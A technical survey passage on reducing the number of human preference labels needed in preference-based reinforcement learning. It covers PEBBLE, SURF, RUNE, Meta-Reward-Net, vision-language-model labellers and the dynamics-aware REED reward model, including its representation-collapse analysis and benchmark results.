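The first product, over the labels, contains only the reward, and the second, over the transitions, contains only the dynamics. As Agnihotri and colleagues note, once the two trajectories are given, the label does not depend on the dynamics. If the learner's initial assumptions about the reward and the dynamics are independent, so that *p*(*r*, *P*) = *p*(*r*)*p*(*P*), then learning about *P* does not change the probability of any reward, however many unlabelled transitions the learner sees. The exception is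 when the trajectories come from someone who was already pursuing the goal, because their behaviour is then evidence of what the goal is.

Knowing the dynamics reduces the number of labels needed only if it narrows the set of plausible rewards or leads to better questions. It does neither in the exponential lower bound of Chen and colleagues, where the learner knows the dynamics completely from the start and still has to search.

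REGIME improves the questions. P-OMLE needs extra labels because it asks some of its questions while its model of the environment is still wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm has a similar problem. In each episode, it draws two guesses at the reward and dynamics, computes the best policy for each, and asks the labeller to compare the results. When the guesses disagree about the dynamics but not the reward, the policies may differ for reasons unrelated to the goal, which makes the comparison less useful for learning the reward. Better knowledge of the dynamics makes such questions rarer. It also shows which states the agent can never reach, so those states don't need labels.

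Shrinking the set of rewards requires an assumption that links the reward to the dynamics, for example that actions with the same consequences deserve the same reward. For finite problems in which the labeller compares single steps, the number of labels required by the interface of Wang and colleagues grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. If 10,000 pairs can be sorted by their consequences into 100 groups, and the learner treats each group as one pair, the bound on the number of labels falls by a factor of 10,000. A reward network with features that predict the next state relies on a softer version of the same assumption.

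The assumption can be wrong. Two ways of moving an arm may end in the same position while one uses twice as much energy as the other, and a labeller who cares about energy will prefer the one that uses less. A reward model that groups the two together cannot represent that preference, however many labels it gets. The theorems above would not apply to it either, because they require the true reward to be among the candidates.

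## Saving labels without modelling the environment

Metcalf and colleagues report that dynamics-aware rewards improve label efficiency by an order of magnitude, but several simpler methods that don't model the environment also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Most of them extend the PEBBLE algorithm and could in principle be combined with a dynamics-aware reward model.

### PEBBLE

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so a labeller who compares two of its early segments has little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore begins with about 10,000 steps of exploration and no questions. During this phase, Lee and colleagues give the agent an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

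$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest state in the replay buffer. The reward is −2.3 if that state is 0.1 away and 0.7 if it is 2 away. A robot that has spent its time lying on its back therefore gets less reward for staying there than for getting up. The first questions put to the labeller can then cover a wider range of behaviour.

PEBBLE then trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from transitions that older policies collected. SAC fits a Q-function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Each update moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the reward model gave crawling 0.8 before the labeller had seen any walking, and gives it −0.2 afterwards. If the buffer still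 holds the old 0.8, SAC will keep training the Q-function to value crawling too highly. PEBBLE prevents this by recalculating the stored rewards, which is called relabelling. The survey *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes the computation this requires as the method's main limitation. The computation grows with the buffer and the reward network, so it matters more for camera images than for joint angles.

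With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on the cheetah, walker and quadruped. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, which learns only from fresh experience. Even with 2,100 labels, this version performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. On the quadruped, relabelling improved PEBBLE's performance greatly, and the initial exploration improved it further. With human trainers, a one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with the 900 used by Christiano and colleagues. The trainers were the researchers, so other people might need more labels.

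Robot arm tasks still required many labels. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, report that PEBBLE needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer.

### Asking where the reward models disagree

The best pair of segments to label would be the one whose label improves the agent most, but finding it means considering every trajectory that the updated policy might produce. Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues already used, is a substitute that takes less computation. The program trains several reward networks, usually three, on the same labels but from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the labels determine the reward. The program draws a large batch of random pairs, computes each network's probability that the first segment wins, and keeps the pairs whose probabilities have the largest standard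 deviation across the networks.

Suppose the three networks predict preference probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Both pairs average 0.5, so a rule based only on the uncertainty of the average prediction would rate them equally. The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0, so disagreement sampling picks the first pair, where a label would show which network is wrong. The second pair may be a real tie, in which case its label would reflect only the labeller's randomness.

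The gains depend on the task. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement sampling beat random sampling on the quadruped, even though the scripted teacher judged more of the selected pairs to be ties. Choosing pairs to cover the data evenly did no better than choosing them at random. The PEBBLE experiments showed no extra gain on the simpler walker and cheetah from selecting pairs by disagreement or by prediction uncertainty. Hejna and Sadigh found a clear benefit on a drawer-opening task but none on some other robot arm tasks.

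People also struggle to answer these questions. Hejna and Sadigh report that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to their users, because they differed only slightly in joint positions. To address this, they let users skip questions and mixed in more random pairs. Experiments with a scripted teacher hide this problem, because the teacher can add up the true rewards to any precision. A question can also be informative about the reward but useless to the agent if it concerns behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), a 2024 method called QPA avoids this by choosing questions that match the current policy.

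### SURF: guessed labels and cropped segments

The replay buffer contains far more segments than anyone can label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the unlabelled segments by letting the reward model label pairs itself. It keeps a label only when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these thresholds correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 between the two segments' summed rewards.

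A guessed label contains no new information from the labeller. Training on it makes the model more confident in its existing prediction, which helps when that prediction is right. SURF also crops the two segments to the same shorter length, choosing a random position in each separately, and keeps the original label. The two techniques reinforce each other. When the model gives the guessed label a probability of 0.99, the gradient changes each step's predicted reward by only 0.01 times the learning rate. But SURF guesses the label from the full segments and trains on the crops, where the difference in predicted total reward may be smaller. If that difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the change is twelve times as large.

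Cropping assumes that the labeller would give the same answer about the shorter clips. This is reasonable for walking, where one second looks much like the next, but riskier when a single moment decides the answer. With the arm that waves for 49 steps before pressing a button, a crop that ends early shows only waving but keeps the label "better", which makes credit assignment harder.

On a window-opening task, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward after 400 labels, while PEBBLE's published figure was 2,500. On the walker, guessed labels and cropping each helped, and the gain over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. With camera images as input, 200 labels on the walker gave SURF about the same result as training on the true reward. But when Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, ran SURF's published code on the walker and cheetah with 100 labels and the quadruped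 with 700, it scored almost the same as PEBBLE.

### RUNE: exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE's initial exploration treats all unfamiliar states alike, including new ways of falling over. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, direct later exploration towards states about which the labels say little. Their method, RUNE, takes the ensemble that already exists for disagreement sampling and adds its standard deviation to the reward:

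$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

The starting weight β₀ is 0.05 and each network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06. With ρ = 0.0001, one of the tested values, the weight halves every 6,900 steps. RUNE addresses coverage by leading the agent to states where its learned reward is uncertain, so that the next preference queries can cover them.

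Liang and colleagues also tried using learned dynamics models only to detect novelty, with one bonus for states that a model predicted badly and another for states on which five models disagreed. Both bonuses helped PEBBLE learn in fewer environment steps, but RUNE, which uses the already available reward ensemble instead, did better on every task in the comparison. The table shows some of RUNE's final success rates, with standard deviations over five runs.

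| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

RUNE scores higher in every row, but four successful runs and one failure would give a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40. In two of the rows, one failed run may account for the whole difference. Another weakness is that the bonus disappears wherever all three networks make the same mistake.

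### Meta-Reward-Net: rewards that suit the learner

A small set of labels leaves many reward functions that fit equally well. Meta-Reward-Net chooses among them by checking whether the reward produces a Q-function that also predicts the labels. Liu and colleagues replace the summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the Q-values of each segment's first state and action:

$$P_Q(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0)}{\exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0) + \exp Q(s^2_0, a^2_0)}$$

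Every few thousand steps, the program makes the following update.

1. It copies the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current learned reward.
2. It measures how well the copy predicts the human labels.
3. It works out, by the chain rule, how a change in the reward would have improved that prediction, and changes the reward accordingly.
4. It discards the copy and trains the real Q-function on the new reward.

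The program still fits the reward to the labels in the usual way. With 100 labels on the walker, the cheetah and two arm tasks, Meta-Reward-Net beat both PEBBLE and SURF. With 2,000 labels on the walker and a door-opening task, the methods performed similarly. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate Q-function, but the evidence is weak. On the walker, the squared error of Meta-Reward-Net's Q-function was 0.10 ± 0.02, compared with 0.12 ± 0.04 for PEBBLE's.

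The method also lets the policy influence its own reward. The Q-function estimates what the current policy would achieve from the start of a segment, while the labeller judges what the segment shows. Suppose one old segment starts with the robot upright and ends in a fall, and another starts with it on the floor and ends with it standing. The labeller prefers the second. If the current policy walks well, the Q-function gives the first a higher value because the robot starts on its feet. Step 3 then changes the reward so that starting upright is valued less, although the labeller objected only to the fall. The ordinary fit to the labels limits this distortion but may not remove it.

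### Few-shot transfer from related tasks

Hejna and Sadigh narrow the set of plausible rewards by using other tasks. Opening windows and drawers has a good deal in common with opening doors, so a reward model that has learned the first two should need few labels for the third. They pretrain the model with a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights ψ that fit each earlier task well after one step of training:

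$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

where *D*ᵢ holds the labelled pairs for task *i* and α is the size of the step. On a new task, the program returns to these weights after each batch of answers and refits to all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights instead gave worse results.

After pretraining on ten robot-arm tasks, the method solved nearly all of six new ones with a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with that few labels. This figure excludes the labels for the ten pretraining tasks, which came from known reward functions. If people had to supply those labels too, the method would save labels overall only when used on many new tasks.

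The smaller label budget made it possible to train arm policies with real users. In another test, Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation and moved them to a physical arm, which stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 12 cm for PEBBLE. Pretraining can also bias the reward towards unnecessary steps. In a door-closing task, the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, although slamming the arm into the door is enough. Hejna and Sadigh expect that a task very different from the pretraining tasks would be better learned from scratch.

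### Replacing the person with a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can supply labels without taking up human time. An early approach used the similarity between a camera image and a written goal directly as the reward. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such scores as often noisy and sensitive to the wording of the goal. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) instead has the model compare two images. The model first describes how well each achieves the goal, then turns this description into a label in response to a second prompt.

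Most of these systems compare single images. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) does so because judgements of several images or video are still less reliable in complex scenes. Comparing single images removes the credit assignment problem, since each label concerns one moment, but a still image does not show speed, smoothness or effort. The approach therefore suits tasks such as putting an object in a drawer much better than tasks that depend on gait. Someone also has to describe the goal in words, whereas a human labeller can recognise a good backflip without being able to specify one.

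A machine can answer questions that would tire a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the model rank several images at once and fits the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \dots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp R_i}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp R_j}$$

Each factor is the probability of choosing the next item from those that remain. Four images have 24 possible orders, so one ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits instead of one.

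Collecting more machine labels does not correct errors that the labelling model makes consistently. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) therefore combines labels from image-text similarity with selected answers from a more reliable labeller, and uses those answers to retrain the similarity-based one. Another option is a loss that gives less weight to surprising labels, such as the mean absolute error, 1 − *p*, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points to. Here *p* is the predicted probability of the recorded answer. The gradient of this loss is *p*(1 − *p*), while that of the usual cross-entropy loss is 1 − *p*, so a label with *p* = 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect. This protects the reward model from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from correct labels that contradict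 the model's predictions.

### The baselines of 2026

PEBBLE is still the usual starting point and remains vulnerable to label errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests PEBBLE and RUNE with different kinds of label error. On a hammering task, PEBBLE's return fell from 2,478 with 10% of labels flipped at random to 1,608 with 20% and 437 with 30%. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends PEBBLE to handle several labellers of varying reliability, and compares the result with plain PEBBLE and two descendants, RIME and MCP, which it calls strong baselines. RIME filters out suspicious labels, but neither RIME nor MCP is designed to handle a labeller who consistently prefers the worse segment, which is one of the cases tested.

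*UBP2* uses RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net as baselines for label efficiency without a dynamics model, and reports that planning with a dynamics model is substantially more label-efficient than either.

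## Building next-state prediction into the reward model

PEBBLE does not use next states to train its reward network, although its replay buffer stores one for every step the agent takes. If two actions in different states lead to the same result, the network needs preference labels to learn that their rewards should be similar. A dynamics-aware reward model learns the results of actions from unlabelled transitions, so it has less to learn from the labels.

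### What "dynamics-aware" means

A reward model is dynamics-aware if its features or its training signal encode the effects of actions. The learned reward can be written as r̂(*s*, *a*) = *h*(*z*(*s*, *a*)), where *z* is the feature vector the network computes from the state and action, and *h* is the last layer, which maps *z* to a reward. The features are dynamics-aware to the extent that a simple function of *z*(*s*, *a*), such as a weighted sum, predicts the next state *s′*. A researcher can test this by freezing the features, fitting such a function to new transitions and measuring its error. The function has to be simple because *z* might just contain copies of *s* and *a*, and a large enough network could predict *s′* from those alone.

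Knowledge of the dynamics can enter preference-based reinforcement learning in four places:

- **The reward's features.** The network learns to predict next states as well as preferences.
- **The division of credit.** A predictive model estimates which steps of a segment mattered and gives them more of the credit.
- **The choice of questions and planning.** *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, for example, generates varied segments for the labeller from a learned model instead of running the robot.
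- **The labeller's own judgement.** A person who knows how the environment works may judge a segment by what it is likely to lead to later.

"Dynamics-aware" also has other uses. *Dynamics-aware Embeddings* (2020) applies it to representations of states and action sequences that help a policy learn. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna et al., 2022) applies it to a measure of how much two reward functions differ. An earlier measure evaluated rewards at transitions that may be impossible in the environment, where a learned reward is unreliable. The new measure uses an approximate dynamics model to keep the evaluated transitions close to the reward's training data. The reward functions it compares need not encode any dynamics.

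A reward model's features can encode the dynamics even if its reward values don't depend on them, and vice versa. Suppose an engineer swaps a robot's left and right controls. A labeller who wants the robot to reach the right-hand wall will now prefer the opposite action in every state, so the values of *r*(*s*, *a*) change with the dynamics, but a labeller who only wants the robot to save energy will give the same answers as before. Dynamics-aware features can support both rewards because the last layer can weight them to fit the labels. Given enough labels, an ordinary PEBBLE network can also learn the first reward without predicting next states. Regret depends more heavily on the dynamics because it compares an action with what the agent could have achieved instead.

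### A corridor with six outcomes

A robot stands in one of six cells in a row and can move left, move right or stay. If it moves into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. There are 18 state-action pairs, so a reward model that treats each pair separately must learn 18 numbers. Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, which leaves 17 unknowns.

But there are only six outcomes, and three pairs lead to each. The robot can reach cell 3, for example, by moving right from cell 2, staying in cell 3 or moving left from cell 4. If the labeller cares only about where the robot ends up, these three pairs have the same reward. The model then has six numbers to learn, or five up to an additive constant. Even if the labeller could state the exact difference in reward between two segments, the learner would need at least 17 comparisons to learn a separate reward for each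 pair, and at least five to learn one for each outcome. A real labeller says only which segment is better, with some noise, so both numbers would be larger.

Each label also applies to more comparisons. Suppose the labeller prefers moving right from cell 5, which ends in cell 6, to moving right from cell 2, which ends in cell 3. A model that predicts these outcomes can apply the same preference to all nine comparisons between a way of reaching cell 6 and a way of reaching cell 3. Learning the outcomes takes environment steps but no labels, and in this corridor a robot that starts in cell 1 can try all 18 cell-action pairs in 18 steps.

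Now suppose the labeller also cares about effort, and would rather see the robot stand still in cell 6 than push against the wall there. Both actions end in cell 6, so a model with one reward per outcome gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Its loss on these comparisons can't fall below 0.69 per label, however many labels it gets, and an agent trained on it has no reason to stop pushing. Adding one number for the effort of moving would solve the problem and raise the number of unknowns only from five to six, but the designer would need to know in advance that effort matters. If all 18 pairs are kept separate, the designer doesn't need to know this, but there are again 17 unknowns. A more practical model would give similar rewards to actions with similar outcomes by default, but could still separate them if the labels required it.

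### The REED network

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) introduced a reward model of this kind, called REED, in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. REED adapts self-predictive representations (SPR), a technique that other researchers had used to help policies learn from less experience. The table lists the parts of the network, with the sizes that Metcalf and colleagues used for the simulated walker in their later paper.

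| Part | Input | Numbers in output | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder *f*ₛ | State | 20 | Reward and next state |
| Action encoder *f*ₐ | Action | 10 | Reward and next state |
| Fusion network *f*ₛₐ | Both encodings | 256 | Reward and next state |
| Reward head | Fused features | 1 | Reward |
| Next-state predictor *g* | Fused features | 20 | Next state |
| Projection head *h*₁ | Predicted or actual encoding of the next state | 5 | Next state |
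| Prediction head *h*₂ | Projected prediction | 5 | Next state, with one of the two losses |

For a transition from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ under action *a*ₜ, the network first computes the fused features

$$z_t = f_{sa}\big(f_s(s_t),\, f_a(a_t)\big)$$

From these it computes a prediction ŷ, which it compares with a target *y* taken from the actual next state:

$$\hat y = h_2\big(h_1(g(z_t))\big), \qquad y = h_1\big(f_s(s_{t+1})\big)$$

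The reward comes from the same features:

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = \tanh(w \cdot z_t + b)$$

The reward head is therefore a weighted sum, followed by a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

PEBBLE's reward network joins the raw state and action into one input. REED encodes them separately because the prediction target has to describe the next state alone. If the target also included the next action, it would depend on the policy that chose that action, and so would the reward. The extra encoders add well under 1% to the number of weights. When Metcalf and colleagues used REED's architecture in PEBBLE without the next-state training, it made no meaningful difference overall.

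The next-state predictor is a single linear layer, so the encoders and the fusion network, which the reward also uses, have to learn most of the effects of actions. A deep predictor could learn these effects by itself, and the fused features would then not need to represent them.

Unlike the corridor model with one reward per outcome, REED can assign different rewards to actions with the same outcome. On the walker, the predictor and both heads are linear, so the comparison of ŷ with *y* depends on at most five combinations of the 256 fused features. Two actions with the same outcome should agree on those five combinations, but their features can differ in other ways. If those differences contain information about effort, the reward head can use it. However, next-state training does nothing to preserve information that doesn't help predict the next state. This problem is milder on a simulated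 robot than in the corridor, because a harder push usually changes the speed of the joints, which is part of the next state.

### Two ways to score the prediction

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED with two losses. The first is the negative cosine similarity

$$L_{\cos} = -\cos\big(\hat y,\, \mathrm{sg}(y)\big) = -\frac{\hat y \cdot y}{\lVert \hat y \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

which is −1 when the prediction and the target point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A prediction of (3, 4) has a loss of −0.96 if the target is (4, 3), and −1 if the target is (6, 8), because length does not count.

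The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. The program computes *y* as usual but treats it as a constant when calculating how to change the weights. It therefore calculates each update to move the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. The target still changes between updates because it comes from the same state encoder.

The second loss is contrastive, which means that it also compares mismatched pairs:

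$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y,\, \mathrm{sg}(y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(y,\, \hat y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here the ŷₖ are predictions for other transitions in the same batch that have different next states. The loss is low when a next state matches its own prediction much better than it matches the others. The usual version of this loss also includes the matching pair in the denominator, but the published formula leaves that pair out. The contrastive version of REED does not use the prediction head.

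The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss, and Metcalf and colleagues set it to 0.005, which is very low. Suppose the batch contains 11 mismatched predictions. If the matching pair has a cosine of 0.99 and the mismatched ones have 0.98, dividing the gap of 0.01 by τ gives 2, and the loss is ln 11 − 2, or 0.40. If all 12 cosines are equal, the loss is ln 11, or 2.40.

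### The order of training

REED adds three steps to PEBBLE's loop, all before the program chooses which questions to ask. On the walker, the program runs the following sequence every 20,000 environment steps.

1. It adds the latest transitions in the replay buffer to the data for next-state prediction.
2. It trains the encoders, the fusion network, the predictor and the heads on batches drawn from all these transitions, without using any labels.
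3. It copies the weights of the encoders and the fusion network into the reward model.
4. It chooses new pairs of segments by disagreement sampling and sends them to the labeller.
5. It fits the reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. It recalculates the stored rewards and returns to training the policy.

The method uses three reward networks, as in PEBBLE, each with its own next-state predictor. The program runs the next-state training before choosing questions, so that the features already reflect the newest behaviour when it looks for pairs on which the networks disagree.

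Next-state prediction can train on far more data than preference learning can. With a budget of 50 labels, the walker's labeller answers five questions per session, so the tenth and last session comes after roughly 200,000 environment steps. Next-state prediction can use all of these steps, while the labelled segments contain at most 5,000 of them (50 pairs of 50-step segments). The additional data contain no preferences, so they can reduce the number of labels needed only because the reward is a weighted sum of features that also predict outcomes. The Bayesian argument above requires this kind of link between reward and dynamics.

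By default, the network predicts one step ahead. Predicting further ahead made little difference when the agent received exact readings of its body and surroundings. Metcalf and colleagues had the network predict five steps ahead for camera images of the robot arm, where consecutive frames look almost the same.

### Why it might help, and what it costs

Metcalf and colleagues start from the observation that people find it hard to judge a single state and action. They infer that people's own reward functions probably concern outcomes, and offer three hypotheses:

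1. A reward model must represent how states, actions and next states are related in order to learn preferences about transitions.
2. Learning to predict the next state helps the reward generalise across states and actions with similar outcomes.
3. Training on every transition the policy experiences makes the reward estimates more stable while the reward and the policy are both changing.

The first hypothesis is too strong as worded. When the dynamics are deterministic, the state and action determine the next state, so an ordinary reward network can represent any preference about transitions, though it may need more labels to learn one. When the dynamics are random, REED has the same limitation as an ordinary network, since its reward depends only on the current state and action. If the same step sometimes makes the robot slip and sometimes doesn't, both outcomes get the same reward.

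The second hypothesis extends the corridor argument from identical outcomes to similar ones. It is the most plausible of the three, provided that the labeller's preferences follow outcomes. The third addresses the problem that the policy must learn from a changing reward. Features trained on the whole buffer should limit these changes, although the weights that turn the features into rewards are still learned from the labels alone.

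Next-state training requires extra computation. On the walker, each session includes 20 epochs of it in batches of 12 transitions. If an epoch covers the whole buffer, a session takes about 330,000 gradient steps per network when the buffer holds 200,000 transitions. The networks are small, and the 2022 experiments ran on a single graphics processor. Metcalf and colleagues list the added computing and time among REED's limitations but don't quantify them. The predictor and the heads aren't used to calculate rewards, so relabelling the buffer takes about as much computation as before.

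### Why the features can collapse

The cosine loss can be minimized without learning the dynamics. If the state encoder produces the same output for every state, which is called representation collapse, one constant prediction is always correct and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. If the fused features also become constant, the reward model gives every segment the same total and has learned nothing from the labels.

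Chen and He (2020) demonstrated this danger when they introduced the loss in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. They trained a network to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of the same image, whereas REED uses consecutive states. With the stop-gradient, a simple classifier using the network's features correctly identified 67.7% of test images from 1,000 categories. Without it, the loss quickly reached −1 and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Removing the prediction head while keeping the stop-gradient also gave 0.1%.

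The stop-gradient does not remove the constant solution. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, point out, it leaves the loss itself unchanged and alters only the direction of the updates. A simplified case with a single feature shows why that can be enough. Let φ(*s*) be one number for each state, and let the predictor multiply it by *p*, so that the error for a transition from *s* to *s′* is *e* = *p*φ(*s*) − φ(*s′*). Suppose training minimises the average squared error, and *p* is always the best multiplier for the current φ, which implies that the average of φ(*s*)*e* is zero. The overall size of the feature then changes at the rate

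$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_s \phi(s)^2 = \begin{cases} -4\,\mathbb{E}[e^2] & \text{without stop-gradient} \\ 0 & \text{with stop-gradient} \end{cases}$$

The stop-gradient keeps the feature the same size. Without it, the feature keeps shrinking as long as there is any error, because shrinking the numbers also shrinks the differences between them.

A single feature could still become a non-zero constant. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that with several features, training also preserves the angles between them, so features that start out different cannot become identical. Their theorem assumes a linear representation, a fixed policy and a predictor that is optimal at every moment. In small random environments, the features began to align when Tang and colleagues either removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the optimal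 predictor. REED updates its predictor and encoders together by ordinary gradient steps, so the theorem does not guarantee that REED avoids collapse. REED also takes its targets from the current encoder, whereas the original SPR takes them from a slowly updated copy of its encoder, which prevents them from changing erratically between steps (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

The formula also suggests that collapse is more likely when next states are hard to predict, since the feature shrinks in proportion to the squared error. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of classification. Collapse did not occur when the model could match every example to its class, but a small share of examples it could not match caused a slow collapse after accuracy had already risen. Random dynamics could have the same effect in REED, although Yao and colleagues did not study reward models.

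Similarity between states also raises the risk of collapse. In the robot arm tasks, pairs of states from the replay buffer have an average cosine similarity of 0.9. If their encodings are equally similar, a network that predicts the encoding of a random state has an average loss of −0.9, and learning the dynamics can lower it by only 0.1. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw with the cosine loss on these tasks to this similarity.

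The preference labels should help prevent the encoder's features from collapsing to a constant. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) notes that a constant encoder makes its own next output trivially predictable, so next-state prediction needs a second requirement, such as predicting the reward. In REED, the labels provide one, because constant features give a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 on every comparison with a clear winner. But the next-state training in step 2 uses no labels, so the Bradley-Terry loss cannot prevent collapse during those epochs.

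The contrastive loss resists collapse even without the preference labels. If all states share one encoding and all predictions are identical, the cosines are equal and the loss in the earlier example is 2.40. Raising the matching pair's cosine only 0.01 above the others reduces the loss to 0.40, so constant features are far from the minimum. The low temperature also makes the loss sensitive to small differences between similar states.

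The network can still reduce the contrastive loss by using shortcuts. In the robot arm tasks, the state includes the goal position, which differs between episodes but stays the same within each one. Metcalf and colleagues point out that this makes the prediction task trivial. The network can match most next states to their predictions by the goal position alone, without learning how the arm's actions change the state.

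## What the experiments on next-state prediction show

Next-state training should reduce how much REED's reward model has to learn from preference labels. The main evidence for this comes from 2023 experiments by Metcalf and colleagues. They report in their abstract that, on three simulated bodies, REED performs as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. In their tables, when the agent receives exact readings of its body, REED matches this claim on the quadruped, comes close on the walker and falls short on the cheetah. On robot arm tasks, most of the gain seems to come from a network change unrelated to next-state prediction.

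### The tests

Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and to PrefPPO, the on-policy version of the 2017 method, and tested it with both of its losses, cosine and contrastive. The walker, quadruped and cheetah experiments used 50 to 1,000 labels (up to 2,000 for the quadruped). Two arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target, used 2,500 to 20,000. The six scripted teachers of B-Pref provided the labels, and the researchers repeated every condition with ten random seeds.

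All scores below are normalised returns averaged over the whole of training, so a method that merely learns faster gets a better score.

### How many labels REED saves

The table gives the scores with the oracle teacher and exact readings.

| Task | Method | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| | REED, cosine | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
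| | REED, contrastive | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| | REED, cosine | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | REED, cosine | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With 50 labels, the better version of REED scores two to three times as high as PEBBLE on every task. On the walker, the difference is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

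The tenfold saving holds on the quadruped, where both versions of REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500, but the savings on the walker and cheetah are smaller. On the walker, REED reaches 0.66 with 50 labels. Judging by its score of 0.59 with 250 labels, PEBBLE would need about 350 to match that, so the saving is about sevenfold. On the cheetah, PEBBLE needs 200 labels to match the 0.70 that REED reaches with 50, so the saving is fourfold.

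The reduction in labels also depends on how well the agent has to perform. On the cheetah, REED needs roughly 400 labels to match the score of 0.86 that PEBBLE reaches with 500, which is only a small reduction. On the walker, contrastive REED needs about 250 labels to match PEBBLE with 1,000. The tenfold reduction holds at a high level of performance only on the quadruped, where contrastive REED with 200 labels does as well as PEBBLE with 2,000.

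Small differences in the table are weak evidence because the standard deviations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and the contrastive version appears to do worse on the quadruped with 100 labels than with 50. Choosing the better of REED's two versions after seeing the results also somewhat overstates its performance.

### A result printed two ways

The contrastive version's 0.83 on the quadruped comes from the appendix. The main table lists 0.31 ± 0.18 for the same condition, which would put REED below PEBBLE, and lists 0.83 ± 0.12 for Meta-Reward-Net. The abstract's 83% matches the appendix. The published conference version of Metcalf and colleagues' paper has the same mismatch.

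Most likely, somebody swapped two entries in the main table. The appendix also gives contrastive REED a standard deviation of 0.12, the same value the main table gives for Meta-Reward-Net. The appendix's average over the six teachers, 0.68, is correct only if the oracle result is 0.83. REED scored 0.49 with a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time, so an oracle score of 0.31 would mean that it learned less from a perfect teacher than from that one.

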